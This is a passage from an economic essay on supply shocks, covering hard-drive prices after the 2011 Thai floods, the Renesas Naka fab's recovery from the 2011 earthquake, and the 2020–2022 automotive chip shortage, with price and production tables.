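| 26% (Backblaze, 2009–2011) | 2.4 cents | 82% |
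| 40% (top of the range Rosenthal recalls) | 1.6 cents | 178% |
| 50% (Branwen) | 1.1 cents | 300% |

The delay is two years in every row, because the price had returned to its level of two years earlier. Branwen's figure of two years therefore holds for every baseline, although he reached it by a different method and at an earlier date. The percentage gap, however, is more than eight times as large on the steepest baseline as on the shallowest.

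Yearly halving also gives unrealistically low prices over a longer period. From 4.4 cents a gigabyte in September 2011, it would have brought the price of a 24-terabyte drive down to about 3 cents by August 2026, less than the cost of its metal case.

### A slowdown that began before the floods

Rosenthal argues that the slowdown started in 2010, a year before the floods. His evidence is a review of disk prices by Preeti Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They estimate that by 2014 storage cost more than seven times what it would have if prices had kept falling at their usual pace from 2010.

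That sevenfold gap assumes that prices had been falling steeply. Rosenthal also projected that the gap would reach 130 times by 2020 if prices fell by 20% a year, or 300 times if they fell by 10%. Those figures are correct only if prices had been nearly halving every year under the old trend. If the old trend was instead a fall of 35% a year, in the middle of the range he recalls from early 2011, the 2014 price would be two to three times the price on that trend.

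Rosenthal's explanation for the slowdown doesn't depend on that baseline. In *Storage roundup July 2012* (2012), he quotes a briefing in which Western Digital said density growth had slowed from 40% a year to 20% because the recording method then in use was nearing its limit. The company hoped that the next method, heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), would restore the 40% rate. But HAMR proved "extraordinarily hard to manufacture", Rosenthal wrote in *Bits per square inch vs. Dollars per GB* (2012).

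The new method took much longer than the industry had hoped. In 2009 Kryder forecast that by 2020 a laptop-sized drive with two disks would hold more than 40 terabytes. The Register noted that this would require density to rise roughly fortyfold in six years. Seagate began shipping full-sized HAMR drives of up to 44 terabytes in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate CCO says storage price hikes are ‘the new normal’*. ZDNet Korea's *AI 시대, HDD도 부족하다... 고용량 제품 가격 급등* reports that Western Digital planned to start mass production of its 40-terabyte HAMR drive in 2027.

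Density growth slowed by about enough to explain the slower fall in prices. If the cost of a disk stays the same, density growth of 40% a year lowers the price per gigabyte by 29% a year, and growth of 20% lowers it by 17%. That difference of 12 percentage points equals the drop in Backblaze's Kryder rate, from 26% to 14%. The match is partly luck, because density is not the only influence on price. Rosenthal's co-author attributes about three quarters of the price decline over two decades to density. Even so, the flood is not needed to explain a slowdown of this size.

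Rosenthal and Gupta's projections also did better than Branwen's. In 2014 they drew one line for prices falling 10% a year and another for 20%. When Rosenthal checked the lines against Backblaze's prices in 2017, the actual price was between the two.

Backblaze's records, however, show no slowdown before the floods. The price it paid fell from about 6 cents in January 2011 to 4.4 cents that September, a decline of at least 28% a year after allowing for rounding. Fierce competition may have kept prices falling for a while after technical progress slowed. Rosenthal puts drive makers' profit margins before the floods in the low single digits, which left them little room to keep cutting prices.

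Nor does Rosenthal claim that the floods made no difference. In July 2012, when analysts expected prices to regain their pre-flood level only in 2014, he estimated that without the floods they would have been about half that level by then. His estimate already assumed the slower density growth of 20% a year, along with stable margins. (Three years at that rate lower the price by 42%, slightly less than half.)

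### Mergers and margins

The takeovers that left the industry with three manufacturers were under way before the floods. *Mergers and innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2021) reports that Western Digital agreed to buy Hitachi's drive business on 7 March 2011 and that Seagate announced on 19 April that it would buy Samsung's. After the takeovers, Seagate and Western Digital each had about 40% of the market and Toshiba had about 20%.

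IHS iSuppli found that the average price of a drive rose from $51 in the third quarter of 2011 to $66 in the fourth, and stayed there in the first quarter of 2012. Eddy (2012), in *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods*, reports that IHS said the mergers had enabled manufacturers to keep prices up. The two largest companies' share of the market had risen from 62% to 85%. PC makers worried about supply were also signing long-term contracts at about 20% above pre-flood prices.

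These contracts and the weaker competition help explain why drives stayed expensive after the shortage ended. By July 2012 Western Digital's production had largely recovered and only some of its high-specification products were still in short supply, according to a news report that Rosenthal quotes, so damaged factories don't explain the high prices in the second half of that year well. Higher margins can raise prices considerably. If a manufacturer's margin goes from 3% of the price to 20% and its costs stay the same, the price rises by 21%.

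But a one-time rise in margins raises prices without changing how fast they fall afterwards. The mergers could explain the lower Kryder rate only if they slowed innovation or kept pushing margins up. Bennato and colleagues looked for such effects by using flash storage makers as a comparison to estimate what would have happened without the mergers. The merged companies' research spending rose by 2 to 3 percentage points of revenue, while their number of new patents fell, perhaps because they no longer duplicated each other's work. Newly launched drives cost 19% to 51% less per gigabyte than the estimate without mergers, depending on when the effect is assumed to begin. Only the 51% figure was statistically significant.

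This is weak evidence against the idea that the mergers made storage more expensive. The price comparison relies on eight flash companies, in a market where costs were changing for other reasons, and covers only newly launched models. When the study starts the merger period in 2013 or 2014, it also counts the high prices after the floods as pre-merger prices, which makes later prices look lower by comparison.

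Igami and Uetake modeled the industry as it shrank from a dozen manufacturers to three. In the model, each company can leave the market, invest in better production, buy a rival or do nothing. They inferred the cost of each option from what companies actually chose. The incentive to invest rises steeply as the number of companies goes from one to three. Beyond three, it depends on the company and the period. This suggests going from five companies to three did little harm to innovation.

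Their 2016 draft nevertheless recommended blocking mergers once five or fewer companies remain. The later version, which Igami and Uetake (2020) published in *The Review of Economic Studies*, is more permissive. In his abstract for a talk on it, Igami writes that the current practice of blocking mergers at three or fewer companies strikes approximately the right balance.

Neither result settles what happened to the Kryder rate, because the 2016 model assumes that density doubles about every 12 months however many companies there are. The model therefore cannot show whether the mergers slowed improvements in density. According to Western Digital, density was growing by only 20% a year in 2012.

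### How much the floods explain

The sudden price jump in late 2011 is the easiest part to attribute to the floods. Backblaze's usual drive nearly doubled in price within two months of them, which neither gradual technical change nor takeovers announced half a year earlier would explain. The slower decline since 2013 is the hardest part to attribute to the floods, because the factories were working again by then and there is no obvious way the floods could have slowed growth in storage density years later.

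The causes of the higher prices in the two years in between are harder to separate. If prices had kept falling by 26% a year, Backblaze's pre-flood trend, a gigabyte would have cost 2.4 cents in September 2013, 2 cents less than it did. If slower technical progress alone had reduced the decline to 14% a year from September 2011, a gigabyte would have cost 3.3 cents. Slower progress would then explain about 40% of the gap, and the floods and mergers together would explain about 60%.

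The remaining gap did not close later. Backblaze's price was 35% above the 14% line in September 2013, 43% above it in January 2015 and 42% above it in January 2017. Branwen was therefore right that there was no catch-up, even against a much less demanding baseline than his own. This looks like a level drop, but flood damage may not be the cause. Lasting increases in margins or a pre-flood price that was too low to last would produce the same pattern.

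Branwen describes an earlier accident that raises the same difficulty. In July 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan removed most of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips. Average spot prices rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks, and memory prices then plateaued until about 1997, which Branwen takes as a sign of long-lasting effects. But Jim Handy, an analyst he quotes, says that a shortage was developing before the explosion and that the industry identified substitutes for the resin within a week. Handy attributes the length of the shortage, which lasted until the end of 1995, to other causes.

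### Prices up to 2026

Storage kept getting cheaper for more than a decade after the floods, at roughly the slower rate. *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* reports that Backblaze was paying 1.44 cents a gigabyte by November 2022. The company has published two different averages for 2017, 2.8 and 3.3 cents, so its price fell by between 11% and 16% a year from 2017 to 2022. Backblaze predicted that the ordinary shop price would reach 1 cent by mid-2025, which was close, at least for drives on sale. *Hard Drive Shortage 2026* (Protasov, 2026) records that a 24-terabyte Seagate drive sold for $239 to $249 during 2025, or about 1 cent a gigabyte.

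Then prices started rising. Shop prices rose by an average of 46% between September 2025 and January 2026, according to figures from the website ComputerBase cited in Club386's *HDD prices climb 46% in just four months*. By June 2026, contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row, TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026) reported, citing the newspaper Nikkei. By September, drives had doubled in price, according to Shanklin's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (2026).

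Protasov, whose company sells used drives and so has a financial interest in the shortage, found a new 24-terabyte data-centre drive priced at $670 on 28 August 2026. That is 2.8 cents a gigabyte, which is what Backblaze paid in January 2017. Large customers pay much less. Morgan Stanley estimated the manufacturers' average price for high-capacity drives at about 1.5 cents a gigabyte in June, close to what Backblaze paid in 2022.

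This increase came from AI demand rather than a disaster. Data centres for AI were buying drives faster than manufacturers could supply them, and the manufacturers had reportedly done little to expand their factories in a decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Expect HDD, SSD shortages as AI rewrites the rules of storage hierarchy*. In July 2026 Seagate said that it had already committed most of its high-capacity production into 2028. The mergers may have made the shortage worse, because companies with few rivals have less reason to build spare capacity, and Western Digital and Seagate together have 80% of the world's supply, according to ZDNet Korea. Prices were still high on 28 October 2026, when Bishop (2026) also blamed AI demand in *Why are hard drives so expensive right now?* Comparing 2026 prices with a trend drawn before 2011 would wrongly attribute this increase to the floods.

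## Why did Renesas recover from the 2011 earthquake within months?

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 badly damaged Renesas's factory at Naka, about 70 miles north-east of Tokyo. The factory restarted mass production in the first week of June and reached 90% of its old capacity in September. Carmakers wanted every chip Naka could make, so weak demand did not hold back its output. Western Digital repaired its Thai plants about as quickly, but its customers then wanted fewer drives. Naka recovered quickly mainly because Renesas still had a building, machines and engineers to restart it with.

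### A small plant that carmakers could not replace

Naka's most important products were microcontrollers, small chips that combine a processor, memory and circuits for a particular job, such as controlling fuel injection. A car contains about 50 or more. Renesas had 44% of the world market for car microcontrollers, and Naka alone had 20%, according to Matsuo (2015), *Implications of the Tohoku Earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*.

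Naka accounted for only about 15% of Renesas's capacity. The plant had two production lines in separate buildings. One used mature processes on wafers 200 millimetres across and made car microcontrollers. The other used newer processes on 300-millimetre wafers and made chips for mobile phones.

Renesas's overall capacity figures understated the problem. The earthquake stopped eight of its plants, but Renesas reported that after two weeks only Naka was still shut because of damage. In April the company had about 85% of its earlier wafer-processing capacity back, according to *The aftermath of the Japanese earthquake* (2011), which was all of it except Naka's share. Even so, CIOL described Renesas as a bottleneck that had forced Japan's carmakers to halve production.

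After the earthquake, it emerged that all of Toyota's direct suppliers of electronic control systems bought the same microcontrollers from Naka, as did Honda's three suppliers. Carmakers had believed their risk was spread. Toyota had cut the share of these systems that came from its main supplier, Denso, from 74% in 1992 to 44% in 2007.

Matsuo gives several reasons why other chip makers could not easily take over. The suppliers write their software for one particular chip. Two chips with the same instructions may also respond at different speeds, so engineers would have to retune the whole system and check that the car was still safe. Denso allows about one defective chip in a million, compared with about 200 in a million in consumer electronics. Buyers also certify the production line, which limits how freely a chip maker can change its machines or methods. Even other Renesas plants could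 not easily take over, because Renesas was formed from the chip businesses of Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC, which had each developed their own way of making chips.

### Which targets Renesas met

Renesas revised its schedule repeatedly. Matsuo gives the March estimate of six months, and Evertiq's *Renesas restarts Naka operations ahead of schedule* gives the 28 March and 22 April targets. Evertiq's *Renesas* (2011) gives the May schedule, and Renesas (2011) gives the June one.

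| Date of schedule | Start of mass production | Full supply to customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 March | 1 September | |
| 28 March | July, for part of the plant | |
| 22 April | 15 June, for the 200 mm line | |
| 11 May | 1 June (200 mm) and 6 June (300 mm) | End of October |
| 10 June | Achieved on 1 and 6 June | End of September |

Test production began on 23 April on the 200 mm line and two days later on the 300 mm line. Mass production started on the dates set in May, about a month ahead of the first public target.

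The remaining targets are harder to check. In May, Renesas expected wafer input, the number of new wafers it could start, to return to its earlier level by the end of July. It expected full supply by the end of October, then in June moved that date up to the end of September. The supply target included chips from other Renesas plants and outside foundries as well as Naka. The best check on it is Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery* (2011), an interview with a Renesas executive, which reports that Naka reached 90% of its original capacity in September. Other sites were already supplying the equivalent of 10% of Naka's capacity in June, so total capacity probably recovered on time even though Naka's own did not.

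If the 90% refers to wafer input, the chips from those wafers reached customers months later, because a wafer goes through many processing steps and the finished chips then need packaging and testing. Matsuo puts the time from wafer input to shipment at two months. In its May schedule, Renesas allowed three months, from the first wafers on 1 June to the first shipments at the end of August.

This lag matters most when a shock ruins the wafers already on the line. The factory can finish any that survive once it restarts, but customers waiting for replacements have to wait for the repairs and then for a full production cycle. Naka began processing wafers for mass production again after 82 days, but its first newly made chips were not due to ship until August, five to six months after the earthquake.

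In the terms above, Naka's capacity dipped and then returned to level. An existing fab's capacity changes little from year to year unless its owner expands it, so the old level was probably close to the baseline, which would make the dip a catch-up as well.

If wafer input rose steadily after 1 June, Naka lost roughly four months of production in all, or about 5% of Renesas's annual capacity. There is no sign that Naka later made up the loss.

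### How the repair worked

The earthquake brought down walls and ceilings at Naka and destroyed or damaged hundreds of precision machines. People could walk in street shoes through clean rooms that are normally kept free of dust. *Social Capital, Sensemaking, and Recovery* (Olcott and Oliver, 2014) draws on interviews with managers at Renesas and four other companies, held while the recovery was still under way. It divides the repair into three phases: workers restored the building and the clean rooms, then repaired or replaced the machines, and finally restarted the process and adjusted it until the chips were good enough.

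Outside help didn't arrive until day 17, mostly because the site had no electricity, and Renesas used the wait to plan. Up to 2,500 outsiders then worked at the plant at once, around the clock. Renesas estimated their contribution at about 80,000 working days, which averages about 1,200 people a day until the restart on 1 June. The workers came from 200 to 400 companies, including carmakers, electronics firms and machine makers, and Japan's association of car manufacturers did much to organise them. The companies signed no contracts beforehand and agreed to settle the costs later.

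Most of these people had never worked in a chip factory. Renesas's engineers taught them what dust particles do to a chip and why the clean rooms had to come first. Representatives of the companies met in one large room, where they wrote each team's progress and problems on the walls and reassigned people as the work changed. Without engineers who knew the production lines, the extra workers would have been much less useful.

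Matsuo credits this help with cutting the repair from six months to three, as do Olcott and Oliver, but it may have saved less time than that. Renesas made the six-month estimate ten days after the earthquake. A week later, on about the day the first helpers arrived, it was already aiming for July. But the July target may have assumed that help was coming, so the help could have saved anywhere from one month to three.

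Matsuo compares the damage at Naka with a 1997 fire at Aisin Seiki, which made most of Toyota's supply of certain brake parts. Other suppliers quickly began making the parts, and Toyota's production was nearly normal within six days. No other supplier could start making Naka's microcontrollers within days, so Toyota's network sent people to repair the factory instead.

Renesas moved some production elsewhere. In April its plants at Saijo, Tsugaru and Tsuruoka began making some of Naka's products, and it started transferring others to foundries. It chose GlobalFoundries partly because that company had taken over an old Hitachi fab. Naka had also once belonged to Hitachi, and some Renesas engineers knew that the old fab could make the chips. Yet three months after the earthquake, the other plants and foundries together supplied only a tenth of Naka's former capacity, and both of Naka's own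 lines were running again by then. Renesas planned to raise the other sites' share to half by October.

Repairing the Naka plant was quicker than moving production elsewhere because Naka already had the machines, the production recipes and the customers' approvals. The newer 300 mm line restarted only five days after the older one, so the age of the process seems to have mattered less than the state of the equipment.

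Toshiba (2025) reports that its fab in Iwate, farther north than Naka, needed 80 days to return to its earlier operating rate, although power was back after two days. The slowest jobs were repairing exhaust ducts and then repairing, adjusting and checking the machines. Toshiba also abandoned an old line for small wafers. The damage was probably lighter than at Naka, where mass production had only just resumed after 82 days. The two cases suggest that a badly shaken fab needs about three months to restart, and several more to reach full output if the damage is as severe as at Naka.

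### Why Toyota needed three months

Most of Toyota's Japanese assembly plants were far from the earthquake and undamaged, but they stood still for two weeks for want of parts. Matsuo's figures, which come from the industry association, compare each month's car production in Japan with the same month of 2010:

| Month of 2011 | Toyota | Nissan | Honda | All carmakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
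| March | −63% | −52% | −63% | −57% |
| April | −78% | −49% | −81% | −60% |
| May | −54% | +1% | −53% | −31% |
| June | −16% | +2% | −51% | −14% |
| July | −13% | +15% | −19% | −9% |
| August | +12% | −3% | −17% | +2% |
| September | +1% | −7% | −21% | −5% |
| October | +34% | +33% | +18% | +20% |
| November | +5% | +25% | −38% | +5% |
| December | +17% | +25% | +11% | +13% |

(Olcott and Oliver print the March figures as the share of output that remained, which makes the losses look smaller than they were.)

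Toyota was delayed partly because it knew its direct suppliers and their suppliers, but generally not the companies further back. It took a week to list the 500 parts, from 200 locations, that would be hard to get. The list was down to 150 parts in April and 30 in May.

On 22 April Toyota expected normal production only in November or December. On 11 May, the day Renesas published its faster schedule for Naka, Toyota brought that date forward to June. New chips from Naka were still months away, so Toyota's June recovery must have relied on other supplies. Design News reports that Renesas drew on its stocks, moved some production to fabs in Singapore and Taiwan, and offered more capable microcontrollers in place of missing ones. A firm date for new supply may also have helped, because it lets buyers use up stocks they would otherwise save.

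Matsuo suggests that shared dependence on Naka may explain why Nissan recovered in two months, Toyota in three and Honda in four. The evidence is thin. Toyota was also short of rubber parts, chemicals and small items such as screws and springs, and nobody has worked out how many cars it failed to build for lack of microcontrollers alone. Matsuo had advised Renesas and its predecessors for ten years, worked mainly from newspaper reports and Renesas's announcements, and acknowledges that the study lacks Toyota's perspective.

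Car output rose above its 2010 level after the initial recovery, which made up for some of the lost production. If all months count equally, Japan's carmakers lost about 1.7 months of production from March to July, compared with 2010, and regained about a fifth of it by December. Toyota regained about 30% of its loss and Nissan about 90%. Honda regained nothing, partly because the Thai floods interrupted its production in the autumn. These estimates assume that output would otherwise have stayed at its 2010 level.

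Carmakers could catch up this way because assembly plants can add shifts when parts arrive. A chip factory that already runs day and night has much less room to catch up.

### How far the losses spread

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, measured how the disaster affected companies elsewhere in Japan. They used credit-agency records that list the suppliers and customers of hundreds of thousands of firms, and identified about 21,000 firms headquartered in the worst-hit municipalities. They compared the sales growth of firms linked to this group with that of firms five or more links away. To avoid counting direct damage, they left out all other firms in the four worst-hit prefectures.

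| Link to a firm in the disaster area | Sales growth in the following year, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Customer | −3.8 |
| Customer's customer | −2.8 |
| Supplier | −3.1 |
| Supplier's supplier | −2.1 |

Firms in the disaster area grew 3.3 points more slowly than firms elsewhere, so their customers suffered about as much as they did. Power cuts do not explain the pattern, because the losses also spread to western Japan, where a largely separate electricity grid kept working. When Carvalho and colleagues shuffled the supply links at random, the effect almost disappeared. Among firms with a single plant, which could not have had a damaged factory of their own in the disaster area, the effect was smaller, at 2.3 points for both customers and suppliers.

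They used these results in a model of the economy and estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's growth in the following year by 0.47 percentage points. They estimated that the drop would have been less than half as large, 0.21 points, without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country.

The study's results do not measure the effect of losing Naka. The factory was outside the municipalities the study counts as the disaster area, so its customers count as having a disaster-hit supplier only if they also bought from a firm in that area. The study also describes the average supplier, and finds that firms could to some extent replace one supplier's goods with another's over the year. Carmakers could hardly do that with Naka's microcontrollers.

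The study also doesn't show a lasting loss for Japanese industry. Industrial production was 13.4% lower in April 2011 than a year earlier, but by February 2012 year-on-year growth had returned to its pre-earthquake rate. Because that growth was measured from February 2011, just before the earthquake, production had caught up with its earlier trend. In the four worst-hit prefectures, production was still about 3.5% below its old level.

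### Later stoppages at Naka

Naka has stopped several times since, which gives a rare chance to compare different kinds of damage at one site.

| Start | Cause | Time to regain full wafer capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2016 | Earthquake | 3 days |
| February 2021 | Earthquake | 8 days |
| March 2021 | Fire | More than two months, as planned in April |
| March 2022 | Earthquake | 10 days |

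The 2016 dates come from Renesas, the February 2021 dates from Evertiq's *Renesas Naka facility is back to full operation*, and the March 2022 dates from Renesas's *Impact of the March 16 Earthquake in the Coast of Fukushima Prefecture* (2022). The fire struck during the wider chip shortage. Renesas's chief executive expected to have half of the affected line's capacity back by the end of April and all of it by the end of May, according to AutoTechInsight's *Renesas expects to restore full operational capacity at fire-hit plant in Japan*.

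The time to full capacity understates the lost production. After the 2022 earthquake, the factory returned to full capacity in ten days, but it lost about two weeks of production on the 200 mm line and three weeks on the 300 mm line because the earthquake had also ruined wafers in progress. Renesas said it was working to recover the shortfall.

After 2011 Renesas strengthened the building and its equipment, and aimed to restart within one month of another equally strong earthquake. The later earthquakes stopped Naka for much less than a month, but they were much weaker, so they do not show that the company could meet that target. The fire is more informative, because Renesas still needed months to recover from a different kind of damage despite its experience with the earthquake ten years earlier.

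Toshiba's record helps to separate the effects of preparation from those of luck. The shaking at its Iwate plant in 2011 was more than twice as strong as at its Oita plant in 2022 or its Kaga plant in 2024. The Oita plant repaired most of its machines in about two weeks but needed 36 days to return to its old operating rate, because it had to wait for replacement quartz parts. Toshiba then built up its stock of these parts, which removed that bottleneck, but the Kaga plant still took 35 days to recover because damaged ducts held up the work for three weeks. Repair workers were also hard to find because the earthquake had struck on New Year's Day.

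Stockpiles of chips protect customers even when repairs can't go any faster. Renesas urged its customers to hold 3.5 to 4.5 months' worth, which would have covered most of the gap in 2011. If Renesas could restart within a month, making new chips would take another two months, so buyers would need about three months' worth.

### Renesas's customers and foundries afterwards

It is much harder to judge whether Renesas lost customers in the long run because of the earthquake. Neither Matsuo nor Olcott and Oliver track its market share in later years, and any loss would have appeared slowly. Chip makers provide samples about three years before they supply a new car part, and then supply it for ten years or more. A carmaker that turned to another chip maker in mid-2011 might therefore not have started buying from it until about 2014.

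By then Renesas had changed for other reasons. Its troubles began well before the earthquake, with losses of $2.9 billion, $1.5 billion and $1.4 billion in the three financial years up to March 2011. In December 2012 it announced a 150 billion yen rescue by a state-backed fund and eight manufacturers, including Toyota, Nissan and Denso. These manufacturers would have had less reason to invest if they could easily have bought their microcontrollers elsewhere. Market share alone would not show whether a fall after 2012 came from the earthquake, the restructuring or ordinary competition.

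Greater use of foundries is a more likely lasting effect, since Renesas planned it in direct response to the earthquake. But Renesas might have done so anyway, because rivals already used foundries more. In 2009 Renesas bought 10% to 20% of its production from foundries, while Texas Instruments bought 55%. Matsuo doubted that makeshift arrangements with foundries could last for car microcontrollers, because a foundry would have to meet unusually strict quality standards and keep old processes running for years to make spare parts.

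## Was the chip shortage of 2020–2022 a loss of supply?

The shortage came mostly from demand growing faster than supply, not from a loss of supply. Chip makers shipped more chips in 2021 than in any earlier year, but factories that could have made car chips were busy with orders from other industries. Carmakers built about 12 million fewer vehicles that year than in 2019. In the 2011 shortage, by contrast, carmakers ran out of microcontrollers because the factory at Naka had stopped.

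### How many chips the industry made

The table below shows worldwide chip sales as reported by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip makers, in *Worldwide Semiconductor Sales Decrease 12 Percent to $412 Billion in 2019* (2020), *Global Semiconductor Sales, Units Shipped Reach All-Time Highs in 2021* (2022), *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year* and the *2025 Factbook* (2025). SEMI, the association of companies that supply chip factories, reports the area of silicon wafers shipped to those factories in *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Start Recovery in Late 2024* (2025).

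| Year | Sales, billion dollars | All chips, billions | Integrated circuits, billions | Wafer area, million square inches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 412 | about 965 | | |
| 2020 | 440 | about 1,000 | 321 | 12,407 |
| 2021 | 556 | 1,150 | 392 | 14,165 |
| 2022 | 574 | over 1,000 | about 408 | 14,713 |
| 2023 | 527 | nearly 1,000 | 391 (forecast) | 12,602 |
| 2024 | 631 | | | 12,266 |

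Integrated circuits, such as processors and memory, make up about a third of all chips by number. The rest are simpler parts, such as single transistors and sensors. The 2019 and 2020 counts of all chips are based on growth rates in the research firm IC Insights' *Semiconductor Units To Rebound, Exceed 1 Trillion Devices Again in 2020* (2020) and *Semiconductor Units Forecast To Exceed 1 Trillion Devices Again in 2021* (2021). The later counts come from SIA's 2022 release, *The State of the Industry Report Highlights Challenges and Opportunities* (2023) and the *2024 State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2024). The two organisations count slightly differently. IC Insights put 2020 just above a trillion chips, while SIA's chief executive said 2021 was the first year above a trillion since 2018, according to Lee (2022), *Global chip sales hit record in 2021, will grow 8.8% in 2022*.

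Chip sales rose by 26% in 2021, partly because the average price rose from 44 to 48 cents. The number of chips still rose by about 14%. Shipments of integrated circuits grew by 22%, the largest rise since 2010 and more than twice the long-run average of 9.4% a year, according to IC Insights' *Total IC Unit Shipments Forecast to Climb 9% This Year* (2022). Factories also took delivery of 14% more silicon, though some of it may have gone into their own stocks.

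The evidence for 2022 is more mixed. Wafer area grew by another 4%, and so did the number of integrated circuits, judging by TechInsights' *Total IC Shipments Forecast to Decline 4% in 2023* (2023). But Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook 2024* puts the average price of a chip in 2022 at 57 cents, which implies sales of about a trillion chips, 12% fewer than SIA counted for 2021. Both can be true if sales of the simplest parts fell. So output of integrated circuits and silicon rose throughout the shortage, but the total number of chips may have fallen in 2022.

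Shipments can grow and still fall short of their earlier trend. The number of chips sold had grown by an average of 8.6% a year since 1978, and the industry shipped a record 1,046 billion in 2018. Growth at that rate from 2018 would have brought shipments to 1,340 billion in 2021, the worst year of the shortage. Actual shipments were 14% lower. Starting from 2019 instead gives about 1,140 billion, slightly fewer than the industry shipped, so by that measure total supply was on trend. The two estimates differ because shipments fell 8% in 2019, before the pandemic.

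Some factories did lose output. *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn't Over (Yet)* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2022) lists a cold spell in Texas, a drought in Taiwan, Covid closures and the fire at Naka. These stoppages hurt buyers of particular chips but were too small to stop total world output from growing.

### How carmakers lost their place in the queue

When the pandemic closed car factories in early 2020, many carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled their chip orders. *The Roadblocks of the COVID-19 Pandemic in the U.S. Automotive Industry* (Coffin, Downing and colleagues, 2022) reports that carmakers' demand for chips fell by 15% that year, while total demand rose by 5% to 9%. People working and studying at home needed computers, and telecoms companies were building 5G networks. Chip makers used the freed capacity to supply those buyers, some of whom paid more.

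Car sales recovered within months, and US car production was back at its 2019 level by July 2020, but the chip-making capacity was no longer available. TSMC made about 70% of car microcontrollers in 2020, so carmakers were now competing with much larger customers for the same foundry's capacity. The car industry accounted for less than 10% of chip makers' revenue and mostly bought cheap, low-margin chips.

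Restoring capacity took months even when a chip maker was willing. According to Coffin and colleagues, a chip maker needs four months to set up a production line again for a chip it used to make, and six months to move production to another site. Switching to a different chip maker takes a year or more, and the carmaker's own approval adds six months to a year. Carmakers were used to adjusting their orders a few weeks ahead. They also held little stock, although after 2011 Renesas had urged its customers to keep several months' worth.

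Reallocation explains how the shortage began better than why it lasted. According to the Chicago Fed, about 95% of the chips in a petrol or diesel car come from mature processes, and analysts put growth in mature capacity at 2% a year, compared with more than 10% for the whole industry. Chip makers earn little on these chips, so they had little reason to build new factories for them.

Meanwhile, the average number of chips per vehicle doubled between 2017 and 2021, or grew 19% a year. If that growth was steady, the 80 million vehicles built in 2021 contained as many chips as 113 million vehicles would have at the 2019 average. The doubling overstates how many more chips a given model needed, because carmakers put scarce chips into their most expensive vehicles, which use more of them.

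Sales figures support the same conclusion. The research firm Gartner, which the Chicago Fed cites, valued the car chip market at $38.7 billion in 2020 and at 8.6% of all chip sales in 2021. That share of SIA's total is about $48 billion, a rise of 24% in a year when car production rose by 3%. Higher prices account for some of the increase, but it is still hard to find a fall in the yearly supply of chips to the car industry after 2020. Carmakers lacked the additional chips they would have needed to build as many cars as before with more chips in each.

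### The Commerce Department's survey

In September 2021 the U.S. Department of Commerce asked companies about the shortage, and more than 150 replied, including nearly every major chip maker. Median demand among buyers was as much as 17% higher than in 2019. Their median stock had fallen from 40 days' worth of chips to less than 5. The department also found the vast majority of fabs running at more than 90% of capacity. The industry regards 80% as nearly full, according to Coffin and colleagues.

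High utilisation separates this episode from the other two. The Thai drive plants were flooded and the Naka factory was being rebuilt, but in 2021 the factories were intact and had almost no room to produce more.

The inventory figure covers only the 160 components that companies named as the hardest to buy, according to Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*. Knight notes in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels* that it is based on answers from 25 chip users. The figure shows how bad the worst shortages were, but not how much stock a typical buyer held of a typical chip.

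Shrinking stocks also add to later demand, when buyers restock. A buyer that goes from 40 days of stock to 5 has used 35 days' worth more than it received, or about a tenth of a year's needs. To get back to 40 days, it must buy that amount on top of its normal use.

### Counting the missing cars

Estimates of lost car production range from 8 million to 35 million cars, largely because they measure different things. The lowest, from the Commerce Department, is that carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 alone than the industry had expected. The other three estimates are in the table.

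| Source | Missing vehicles | Period | Causes included | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P Global Mobility | over 12.5 million | 2021–2022 | Lack of chips | Planned production |
| Allianz | over 18 million | Until 2022 | All, but attributed to chips | 2019 output |
| Chicago Fed | over 35 million | 2020–2022 | All | 2019 output |

S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is - mostly - over for the auto industry* (2023) estimates that the shortage reduced production by more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, including 3.5 million in the third quarter, and by another 3 million in 2022. S&P, which sells forecasts to the car industry, compared the stoppages carmakers announced with its own estimates of what they had planned to build. The insurer's estimate comes from Allianz's *Missing chips cost EUR100bn to the European auto sector*.

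Most of the gap between S&P's figure and the Chicago Fed's comes from 2020. The international carmakers' association OICA, as quoted by Coffin and colleagues, counted 92.2 million vehicles in 2019, 77.7 million in 2020 and 80.1 million in 2021. The loss of 14.5 million in 2020 came mainly from lockdowns, and S&P's figures for missing chips begin in 2021. Without 2020, the Chicago Fed's figure is about 20 million missing vehicles for 2021 and 2022 (the last months of 2022 were a projection), compared with S&P's 12.5 million.

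The two sources also agree about how the causes changed. For 2021, S&P's 9.5 million is about four fifths of the 12.1 million shortfall in OICA's figures. For 2022, its 3 million is somewhat over a third of the roughly 8 million remaining in the Chicago Fed's total. The comparison is rough because the data sets differ, but it fits the Chicago Fed's account, in which chips were the main problem in 2021 and many other parts were also missing in 2022. By the same reasoning, Allianz's 18 million overestimates the damage done by the chip shortage.

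If a carmaker knows that chips won't arrive and lowers its plans in advance, S&P's estimate leaves out the loss. By 2023 S&P's head of production forecasts acknowledged that constraints remained but had become impossible to identify. A smaller error makes the estimate too high. Ford and General Motors built tens of thousands of trucks almost to completion and parked them until the chips came, so some of the vehicles missing in one quarter appeared in a later one.

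Buyers almost certainly wanted the missing cars, at least in 2021. Dealers' stocks were low, and the average price of a new car in the United States passed $45,000 for the first time that September. In late 2012, by contrast, hard drive makers had working factories but too few customers.

### Did the car industry fall a decade behind?

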